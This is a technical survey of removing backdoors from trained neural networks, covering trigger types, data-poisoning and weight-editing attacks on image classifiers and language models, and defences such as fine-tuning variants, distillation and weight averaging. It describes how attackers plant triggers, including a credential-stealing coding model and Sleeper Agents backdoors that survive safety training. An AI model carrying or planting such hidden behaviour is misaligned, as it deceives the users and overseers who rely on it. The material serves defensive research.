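# Model Washing: Removing Backdoors and Other Planted Behaviour from Trained Neural Networks

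## What has to be removed, and what the defender has to work with

Model washing means changing a trained neural network that someone may have tampered with so that the planted behaviour no longer works but the network's ordinary abilities survive. A neural network computes its outputs from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training. Nobody can read a hidden instruction in those numbers the way a programmer can in source code, so a defender who receives a network from a stranger cannot just find the bad part and delete it. Instead, defenders retrain the network, cut pieces out of it or average its weights with those of other networks, and then test how it behaves.

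Research papers mostly call model washing backdoor removal, trojan mitigation, purification (as in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021)) or model sanitisation, the term Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use in *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Some owners mark their own models with a backdoor, a set of inputs with answers chosen in advance and kept secret, so that they can later prove theft. *Neural Network Laundering* (2020) is about removing these marks, and a thief who does so faces much the same technical task as a defender removing a malicious backdoor.

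### What a backdoor is

A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or some other condition. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the definition for image classifiers as a pair of conditions. Let f be the classifier, x an ordinary image and y its correct label. Let B be a function that adds the trigger to an image, and c a function that returns the label the attacker has chosen. The backdoored classifier then satisfies

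f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y).

Usually c(y) is the same label for every image, so the model classifies any image carrying the trigger as, say, "speed limit". In another variant, c(y) = y + 1, so the model assigns each image carrying the trigger to the class after its true one.

The first condition hides the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced these attacks on image classifiers, imagine a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. A backdoored network passes that check because the validation set contains no triggers. The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, according to *TrojAI*, IARPA's overview of a US intelligence research programme on these attacks. A trigger that kept turning up by accident would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

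An attacker gets both conditions by training for both at once. In the formulation of Pang and colleagues, the attacker minimises the average over the training examples of

ℓ(f(x ⊕ r), t) + λ ℓ(f(x), y).

Here x ⊕ r is the image with the trigger r mixed in, t is the target label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label it is compared with. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. Washing means making the first term large again while keeping the second small. The defender can estimate the second term from a few clean examples, but the first depends on r and t, which the defender doesn't know. Washing methods differ largely in what they use in place of the first term.

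Two percentages measure how well a backdoor works and how well washing has gone. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Suppose a ten-class classifier labels 940 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 94%. The tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not already belong to the target class, and the model labels 891 of them as the target, for an ASR of 99%. After washing, the classifier labels 925 clean images correctly and 27 of the 900 triggered images as the target. ASR has fallen to 3%, and clean accuracy has dropped by 1.5 points. The starting figures are close to those of Nguyen and Tran's backdoored network, which had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small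 photographs in ten classes.

The rate at which a washed model puts inputs in the target class should be compared with the rate for a model that never had a backdoor, rather than with zero, because any classifier puts some inputs there by mistake. In one comparison in *Neural Network Laundering*, a network that had never had a backdoor put 2.2% of the examples in the backdoored class (11 mistakes), and the laundered network put 4.5% there (22 mistakes). The measured rate also depends on whether the tester leaves out inputs that truly belong to the target class. In a speech-recognition test in the same paper, a tenth of the marked examples did belong to it, so even a perfectly clean model would have put about 10% of them there.

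A language model has no fixed list of labels, so testers have to define the attacker's output case by case. In place of clean accuracy, they often measure utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They defined ASR as the share of triggered prompts after which the model switched, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered prompts after which it did not. They also tested strings that resemble the trigger without matching it. A well-made backdoor does not activate on those, which makes it harder for a defender to find the trigger by trying likely phrases.

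### How attackers plant one

In most attacks, the attacker adds altered examples to the training set, and the model learns the link between trigger and output along with its real task. Gu and colleagues replaced a portion of the image-label pairs with copies that carried a small fixed patch and the attacker's label. Their patches included a small "x" in the corner of a handwritten digit and a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The Post-it backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

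Many later attacks keep this recipe and change the trigger. Pang and colleagues cover a good number of them with one formula. A mask marks the pixels that the trigger touches, and every other pixel keeps its value. A pixel xᵢ under the trigger becomes

(1 − α)xᵢ + αpᵢ,

where pᵢ is the trigger's own value at that point and α, between 0 and 1, is its weight in the mixture. With α = 1 over a small square, the result is a patch, like a sticker. With α = 0.1 over the whole image, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black trigger pixel becomes 180, and the result is a blended trigger, a faint ghost of a second picture. The pattern p may also depend on the image. Such input-specific triggers are awkward for a defender, because there is no single stamp to recover.

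Nguyen and Tran's attack, WaNet, bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the picture (four by four in their experiments), gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates between the points to get a smooth field of shifts for every pixel. The attacker then clips the field so that no point falls outside the frame, and uses this same field as the trigger every time. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from clean ones, they got 28% of the WaNet images wrong, against 7.4% with patches.

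The first WaNet networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which allowed Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for triggers by optimisation, to detect them. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with a different random warp and the correct label, at twice the rate of the poisoned ones, so that only the chosen warp would set off the backdoor. An attacker can therefore train a backdoor to respond to a narrower range of triggers, and the narrower the range, the less a defender will learn from testing triggers that are close to the real one.

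*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes test models with triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture, or only in one colour. Some triggers were filters that gave the whole image a sepia tone, which defeats any method that looks for a compact patch. An attacker can also leave the images alone and change the labels of, for example, training photographs that happen to contain a red car. Other attacks keep the original labels, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong.

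The simplest trigger in text is a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. The TrojAI testers used some meaningless word combinations and some common idioms. A fact about the context can also be a trigger. For example, the *Sleeper Agents* language models showed their planted behaviour when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Language models are also trained in several stages, and Reese and colleagues list successful attacks on most of these stages, from the initial training on web text to the later stage in which human ratings shape the model's answers.

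An attacker with access to the model can edit its weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues already allowed for this by letting their malicious trainer set the weights by hand. The defender then loses one source of evidence, because the attack doesn't require a poisoned dataset.

Attackers less often change the architecture, the fixed plan of the network's computations, as distinct from its weights. Pang and colleagues describe an attack that adds a small module, which detects the trigger and overwrites the prediction with the target label. Clean accuracy is preserved because the original network stays intact. A defender can spot the module by comparing the model with its published specification, but adjusting only the original network's weights may leave the module unchanged. Most washing research assumes that only the weights have been tampered with.

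Some planted behaviour needs no trigger. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the research group IAPS, distinguishes backdoors from systematic ideological bias, where poisoned data biases a model's answers in every context. Attack success rate can't measure this bias because there are no triggered inputs to count. A tester would instead need some agreed idea of what unbiased answers look like. Nearly all the washing methods in the literature target backdoors, and a method that removes a trigger may not remove ideological bias.

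The line between planted and accidental weaknesses is also blurred. Ordinary training can teach a network false shortcuts, such as treating anything that stands on grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and note that an attacker can exploit them much like deliberate ones. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to fool a network nobody tampered with. When a patch changes a classifier's answer, the cause could be a planted backdoor, a natural trojan or an adversarial example. The TrojAI teams had to build filters to keep plain misclassification from setting off their detectors.

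### What the defender has, and what is missing

The typical defender in this research receives a finished model from somebody else and can run it, inspect its weights and train it further. The defender usually also has a clean set, a small collection of trustworthy examples, which might be only the validation data that Gu and colleagues assumed every user would keep. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) reports effective washing with 0.1% of the clean data, which would be 50 images for a training set the size of CIFAR-10's.

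With language models, the suspect part may be only an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. Adapters can be shared as separate files, and the most common kind is called LoRA. An adapter is enough to carry a backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a single LoRA adapter to put a backdoor into five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The backdoored models behaved normally outside the trigger context. If the underlying model came from a trustworthy source, the defender can use it as a reference model, a second model known to be free of the backdoor.

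Defenders rarely have that. They also do not know the trigger or the target output, and they do not have the original training data. Reese and colleagues chose to work on finished models because organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of how training went. Usually the defender does not even know whether the model has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues expect washing always to reduce clean accuracy, so if there was no backdoor, the defender has lost accuracy for nothing. Pang and colleagues found that the sanitisation methods they tested worked against a variety of attacks, but that the loss of accuracy was significant.

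Other defences act before training or at run time. Filtering the training data removes poisoned examples before the model learns from them, but only the party training the model can do it, and IARPA considers the vast public datasets now in use impractical to secure. Screening inputs at run time leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect the trigger in each input. STRIP, for example, overlays other images on each incoming image and checks how much the prediction varies. If the prediction barely changes, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the image. However, the backdoor remains in the weights, so anyone who copies them without the screen also copies a working backdoor.

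Detection is the closest to washing because it also examines the finished model. However, it only identifies a compromised model, which may have been expensive to build, and does not repair it. Reese and colleagues say that throwing such a model away is often impractical, which is why their programme took up removal in its second phase. They also conclude that complete removal without damage to normal performance remains unsolved.

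### How little it takes to plant one

People have long built on other people's models. By one estimate that Pang and colleagues cite, over 13.7% of deep-learning projects on GitHub already reused at least one pre-trained network in 2016. The evidence on how few resources an attack needs has changed more recently.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned training examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets an outsider run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends reported that this took about an hour and cost under $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. In October, slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* described a similar demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery. For under $50, the company had produced a model with 7 billion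 parameters (roughly, weights) that worked normally as a coding agent but stole credentials when its input contained one trigger phrase. A month later *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security research by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both let attackers run code through coding agents.

These are demonstrations by researchers, and real cases are harder to find. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, in *tech extra the model you downloaded*, points out that nobody has publicly established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. However, a backdoor that works as intended would leave the public little to find.

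The demonstrations concern small amounts of extra training on a finished model. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the web text used, which for a large model is an impossible amount. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models, of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text that suited its size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

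The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate.

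The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours were fairly simple. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that commercial models later go through. Even so, the result undercuts the assumption that scale dilutes poisoned data. It also makes filtering look harder, since the filter would have to catch a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens.

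They did test what happens when training continues on clean text. Using the German-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they waited until ASR was close to 100% and then trained for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended in a complicated way on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. Of two backdoors that both had nearly perfect ASR before the clean training, one faded faster at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

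## Further training on clean data

The simplest wash is plain fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training the suspect model on the clean set and hopes that this removes the backdoor. It relies on backdoors fading during training on clean data, as the ones Souly and colleagues planted in language models slowly did. The objective is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples. It keeps the attacker's term for ordinary inputs and drops the term for triggered inputs without replacing it.

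### Why the backdoor often survives

A toy model shows the problem. Suppose a linear classifier gives the target class the score

s = a·c + v·t,

where c is a list of ordinary image features with weights a, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Poisoned training has made v large, say 10, which is enough to outweigh anything the ordinary features contribute. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For v, the gradient is (∂ℓ/∂s)·t. Every clean image has t = 0, so the gradient is exactly zero and clean training never corrects v.

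Only weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, still acts on v. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, about 95% of v remains, and the trigger still determines the answer. Halving v would take about 139,000 steps, but a typical run in the experiments below (100 passes through 2,500 images, in batches of 256) has only about 1,000.

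In real networks, the same weights usually serve both the trigger and ordinary features, so the effect of clean training depends on the angle between two gradients. One is the gradient of the clean loss, and the other is the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label. A small step of size η down the clean gradient changes the backdoor loss by about −η⟨g_clean, g_backdoor⟩. If the two gradients are at right angles, this term is zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), which builds a backdoor from a single poisoned example placed along one chosen direction, cites earlier work that identified such right angles as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. If the gradients point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and the attacks in *BadCLIP++* (2026) and *Persistent Backdoor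 Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) are designed to produce this alignment.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) took a CIFAR-10 classifier backdoored with a blended trigger and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny from the first batch. They were about as small for neurons that respond strongly to the trigger as for neurons that don't, so fine-tuning did not target the backdoor.

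In other cases, fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, drew a straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones and tested models along it. At the fine-tuned point, the backdoor loss was still low for most of the four attacks they tried. Somewhat further along the line, the attack success rate dropped sharply but the clean loss hardly changed.

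They explain this with a second-order approximation. Poisoned training has already minimised the backdoor loss, so its gradient at the starting weights is close to zero. After a move d, the loss therefore rises by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples the rise. The idea fails if the curvature is close to zero, because even a long move then barely raises the loss.

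### Larger learning rates

One way to move the weights further is to raise the learning rate. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found that a low learning rate left the backdoor working after 100 epochs, while a rate of 0.1 removed it in one epoch but also damaged clean accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, therefore alternates between high rates, which erase the backdoor, and low rates, which repair the damage. The rate climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and back several times, and later peaks at only 0.001. On CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger, plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

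The toy model does not predict this. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay would still leave 61% of v after 10,000 steps. Real networks probably differ because the backdoor and the clean task share weights. Large steps disturb the shared weights, and training on clean data then restores only what the clean task needs.

How well that repair works depends on how much clean data the defender has. In their main experiments, Sha and colleagues gave the defender a clean copy of the whole training set, far more than most defenders have. With only a tenth of it (5,000 images) and the same peak learning rate of 0.1, ASR on the blended trigger stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak to 0.3 made the method work again, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

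The choice of which weights to train also matters. Many users download an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and train a small classifier on top of it. In one test by Sha and colleagues, a backdoored encoder kept an ASR of 99.8% when the user trained only the classifier, but one epoch of training the whole network reduced it to 12.7%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) also reports successful removal with about 1% of the training data when the feature layers or the whole network could change. It describes backdoored models as sitting in sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and successful washing as a move to a smoother minimum.

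### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, looks for smooth minima directly. Instead of the clean loss L at the current weights w, it minimises the worst loss in a neighbourhood around them:

min over w, max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, and ρ sets the size of the neighbourhood. For each batch, the defender first computes the perturbation

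ε = ρT²∇L / ‖T∇L‖,

then takes the gradient at w + ε and applies it to w. Because of the factor T², a weight of 0.2 gets a perturbation 100 times as large as a weight of 0.02 with the same gradient. This is deliberate: Zhu and colleagues had found that neurons with large weights tend to be the ones that respond most to the trigger.

FT-SAM would not fix the toy model, because it perturbs v in proportion to its gradient, which is still zero. The method depends on the backdoor sharing neurons with the clean task, which in practice it often does. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning reduced the average ASR from 95.7% to 38.8%, and FT-SAM reduced it to 2.5%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR to 1.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%.

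Zhu and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 for the blended trigger and for Input-aware, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image.

| Clean images | Blended, plain fine-tuning | Blended, FT-SAM | Input-aware, plain fine-tuning | Input-aware, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 77.2% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 1.1% |
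| 500 | 88.0% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 0.8% |

More data helps plain fine-tuning here, but not reliably. For a third attack, Trojan, fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.6% with 5,000 images, 35.5% with 2,500 and 99.7% with 500. FT-SAM kept ASR below 5% for all ten attacks even with 500 images, but having less data lowered clean accuracy. For a patch trigger, clean accuracy was 92.2% with 2,500 images and 89.0% with 500.

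### Moving away from the old weights

All of these attacks had altered 10% of the training images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested lower poisoning rates in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* and found that plain fine-tuning mostly failed at 5% and below. Across four attacks at 1% and 0.5%, it reduced the average ASR only from 89.9% to 74.4%.

They explain this by the features that the earlier layers pass to the final layer, which is a linear classifier. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the features of triggered images formed a separate cluster. At 1%, they were mixed in with those of real images of the target class, so retraining the final layer alone could not separate the two, and the earlier layers had to change as well. Min and colleagues tried replacing the final layer with random weights, freezing it and retraining everything before it. This reduced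 ASR to 15.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%.

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) keeps the random restart but trains all the layers, and it adds a penalty. If w₀ is the old final layer and w the new one, the defender minimises the average over the clean set of

ℓ(f(x), y) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

The inner product is large when the new classifier's weights, w, point in the same direction as the old ones. Penalising it pushes the two apart, so the earlier layers have to supply different features. The length of w is fixed because the optimiser could otherwise keep lowering the penalty by making w longer. In practice, the defender rescales w to the old length after every step.

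FST does work in the toy model. The restart discards the old v, and the penalty adds a gradient of αv₀ that does not depend on the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and α = 0.2, the values Min and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the penalty changes v by −0.002v₀ at each step, before the rescaling. The clean loss counteracts this push on the weights used to classify clean images, but nothing counteracts it on v.

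On CIFAR-10, over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, FST reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.8% to 0.5% in ten epochs, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point to 93.1%. It kept ASR below 2% with only 50 clean images, the same number with which Yang's 2026 method works. FT-SAM left an ASR of 22.1%, but Min and colleagues tested their own simplified version because the original code was not yet public. With FST, accuracy fell further for a large pretrained network on Tiny ImageNet, from 85.2% to 79.7%.

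Wei and colleagues' method, D3, moves the weights of the linear layers as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the clean loss below a threshold, again with the length of the weights fixed. Against the blended trigger it left an ASR of 0.2%, compared with 11.6% for FT-SAM and 96.1% for plain fine-tuning. It did as well with a clean set of 2,500 synthetic images from a generative model, which makes the need for clean data less of an obstacle. The balance between distance and clean accuracy still has to be set carefully, because quadrupling the weight on clean accuracy raised the ASR for the blended trigger to 23.4%.

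An attacker who expects washing can use sharpness-aware training to put the backdoor in a flat region of the loss landscape. In a test of this attack at its strongest setting, a patch backdoor kept an attack success rate of 71.2% after plain fine-tuning and 54.8% after FT-SAM, but only 1.2% after D3. FT-SAM is therefore a weak choice against an attacker who knows about it. D3 did better because it keeps pushing the weights away from their initial values even when this doesn't reduce the loss on clean data.

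### Why published results disagree

Min and colleagues reported that plain fine-tuning removes a blended trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, but Zhu and colleagues found that it leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 82%. The two groups used different networks, learning rates and clean sets, and apparently such details can decide the outcome. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested plain fine-tuning against the simple patch attack in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench, a shared benchmark, it brought ASR to 5% or less in 11 of 11 models. In their own set-up, with a slightly different network and half the poisoning rate, it did so in only 1 of 8 and left an average ASR of 37%. A defender therefore cannot infer much about their own model from a report that fine-tuning removes patch backdoors.

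The reported effect on clean accuracy can mislead too. Fine-tuning sometimes appears to improve a backdoored model. In Wei and colleagues' results, it raised the WaNet network's accuracy from 91.3% to 93.5%. Xu and colleagues traced such gains to BackdoorBench's configuration, which for three attacks omits the usual reduction in learning rate towards the end of the original training. Those models therefore start out less accurate than they could be, and fine-tuning makes up the difference, as it does for matching models that were never poisoned. The effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning, which removes some neurons before fine-tuning, lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

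### Language models

Super-fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST and D3 date from 2022 to 2024 and were tested on image classifiers. In recent work on language models, researchers have mostly studied when ordinary further training is enough.

Further training on clean data is sometimes enough to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues put their backdoor for harmful requests into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions only. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that conventional poisoning leaves a language model in a sharp, narrow basin, so even modest drift in the weights can take it out of the region where the backdoor works.

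Continued pretraining was much less effective. Souly and colleagues tested the German-switching backdoor a second time, planting it near the end of pretraining with only five batches of poisoned text and then finishing the original schedule on clean text. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took several times as much training as the one before. The model quickly stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger, so the clean training made the remaining backdoor harder to find.

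The content of the clean data seems to matter as much as the amount. Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived later instruction and preference training, while most backdoors that unlock harmful answers did not. The toy model suggests that this is because ordinary safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which train the model directly against complying, but no examples that train it against producing gibberish after a strange string.

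An experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this account. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had a German-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell below 30%, though not to zero, and fewer than 100 examples produced most of the drop. But choosing those examples required knowing what the backdoor does, which a defender usually doesn't know.

The evidence on other backdoors is mixed. Those in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors in tool-using agents remained after fine-tuning on trustworthy data, and backdoors that attackers had edited directly into the weights survived later instruction training. Since some backdoors fade under plain training on clean data, a study of any more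 elaborate washing method needs to compare it with plain training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters by also training them on the same kind of text without triggers.

Raising the learning rate until the backdoor disappears is riskier for language models than for image classifiers. A few thousand clean images cover all ten classes of CIFAR-10, so the classifier can relearn whatever the large steps damaged, but no small clean set covers everything a language model can do. An ability that the clean set never exercises gets no gradient, like the trigger weight in the toy model, so training won't restore it if a large step disturbs it.

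Even moderate fine-tuning can visibly damage a model. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples, its score on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 95% to 50%. Its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound harmful rose from 6% to 29%. Accuracy fell partly because the training data had no multiple-choice questions, so the model often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. The researchers suspect that a better choice of harmless training data would have prevented the loss.

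## Distillation and averaging of models

Clean fine-tuning often fails because nothing in the clean set causes the weights that respond to the trigger to change. The defender can change them using a second model that lacks the backdoor or has a weaker version of it. One method is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Another is to average the weights of the two models.

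### Imitating a fine-tuned copy

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) makes the teacher from the suspect model itself. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set and then freezes it. The student is the original model, with its backdoor intact. The defender trains the student on the same clean images to give the correct labels and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

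To compare where the two networks respond, Li and colleagues use attention maps (which have nothing to do with the attention mechanism in language models). At a given depth, an image classifier produces many channels. Each channel Fᵢ is a grid with one activation for each position in the picture. Squaring the activations and adding them up over the channels gives a single grid,

A = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²,

which is large wherever the channels respond strongly. With A_T for the teacher's map and A_S for the student's, the student minimises the average over the clean set of

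ℓ(f_S(x), y) + β Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

where the sum runs over three depths in the network and β sets the strength of the imitation. Dividing each map by its own length means that only the pattern counts. If the teacher's map over two positions is (4, 3) and the student's is (8, 6), both become (0.8, 0.6) and the penalty is zero. A student map of (6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of about 0.28.

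Li and colleagues argue that summing over the channels gives the backdoor's neurons a gradient even when clean images do not activate them, but this can't be quite right for the squared sum. The derivative of F² is 2F, so a neuron that outputs zero on clean images still gets no gradient, just like the trigger weight v in the toy model. The method's success suggests that in real networks the backdoor's neurons respond at least weakly to clean images.

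With 5% of the training data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% for plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Trojan was the hardest attack to remove, with a remaining ASR of 19.6%. With 1% of the data, the average ASR after NAD was 35.9%.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack was used. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. When β was set too high, at 50,000, the network lost more than 50% of its clean accuracy.

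The result also depends on the teacher. When the untouched suspect model taught its own fine-tuned copy, ASR fell only slightly. Teachers trained from scratch on the clean set removed a patch backdoor, leaving an ASR below 5%. But with so little data, these teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, and they lowered the student's accuracy from 85.7% to between 75% and 79%. A fine-tuned copy of the suspect model is a more accurate teacher but usually keeps some of the backdoor. In runs of 20 epochs, the student overfitted to this partly washed teacher, and presumably to what remained of its backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore recommend stopping as soon as validation accuracy levels off, at around epoch 5.

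Later work found NAD weaker than these results suggest. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD leaves a non-negligible ASR, and they get better results by also matching the relations between attention maps. In *Lethe* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues applied NAD to the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. It left an ASR of 13% to 50% across five attacks and two classification tasks.

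### Training a new student

In NAD, the student starts with the backdoored weights. A defender can instead train a new network with random initial weights, often a smaller one, to reproduce the suspect model's outputs on inputs without triggers. These outputs serve as the training targets, so the defender doesn't need labelled data.

In the toy model, the outcome depends on the starting value of v, because training on clean inputs never corrects it. That value is 10 in the suspect model but only a small random number in a new student.

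Kristopher Reese, who managed the TrojAI programme, told SIGNAL Media that training a smaller model from a larger one is a "pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers" (*Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*). He gave no figures and did not claim that the method removes every trigger.

The toy model suggests that a backdoor would pass to the student if some of the distillation inputs contain the trigger, because the teacher labels them with the attacker's output and in effect poisons the student's training set. A defender who collects unlabelled inputs from the web runs this risk, particularly if the trigger is something natural, such as a red car or a topic of conversation. The backdoor can also survive if the student inherits the teacher's weights, since v then starts out large.

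The other drawback is the amount of training a new student needs. It has to learn everything the defender wants to keep, and it learns only the behaviour that the distillation inputs elicit from the teacher. This may be manageable for a ten-class image classifier, but for a general-purpose language model it could mean repeating much of the original training.

A defender who can produce the trigger has a much easier task. *TMT* (2026), a paper from October, is mainly about detecting backdoors in robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It also tests a wash in which a frozen copy of the backdoored policy is the teacher and the student starts from the same weights. The defender runs two copies of each scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger, but the defender carries out its actions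 in both, so that the two stay in step. Let o be the view without the trigger, õ the matching view with it, u the instruction, π the teacher and π_S the student. The student minimises the average of

‖π_S(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π_S(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖².

The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second trains the student to act as if the trigger were absent. In the toy model, the second term adds the missing examples with t = 1, and training on them pushes v towards zero.

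The test covered three attacks on a set of ten simulated tasks. One used a white patch to make the robot fail, another used a "toxic box" to draw it towards a different goal, and the third used the word "carefully" together with a red dot to make it open its gripper. With the trigger present, the original policies completed at most 0.4% of their tasks, while the washed ones completed 92.2%, 94.8% and 95.5%. Without the trigger, washing changed success rates by −2.2, −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points.

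The paper describes this evaluation as preliminary, and few defenders know the trigger. The detector could help find it, since on tasks outside its training data it flagged 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered runs for the three attacks. But the defender would still have to identify which object or word in a flagged run was the trigger before building the paired scenes.

### Why averaging weakens a backdoor

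Weight averaging needs no training. The defender takes several models with the same architecture and averages each weight across them. This generally works only if the models come from the same pretrained base. Networks trained from different random weights can use different neurons for the same job, so their average usually performs poorly.

Let W₀ be the weights of the base. As an idealisation, write model k as W₀ + s_k + b_k, where s_k is the change that fine-tuning made for the task and b_k is the change that carries the backdoor. The average of n models is then

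W₀ + (1/n)Σ s_k + (1/n)Σ b_k.

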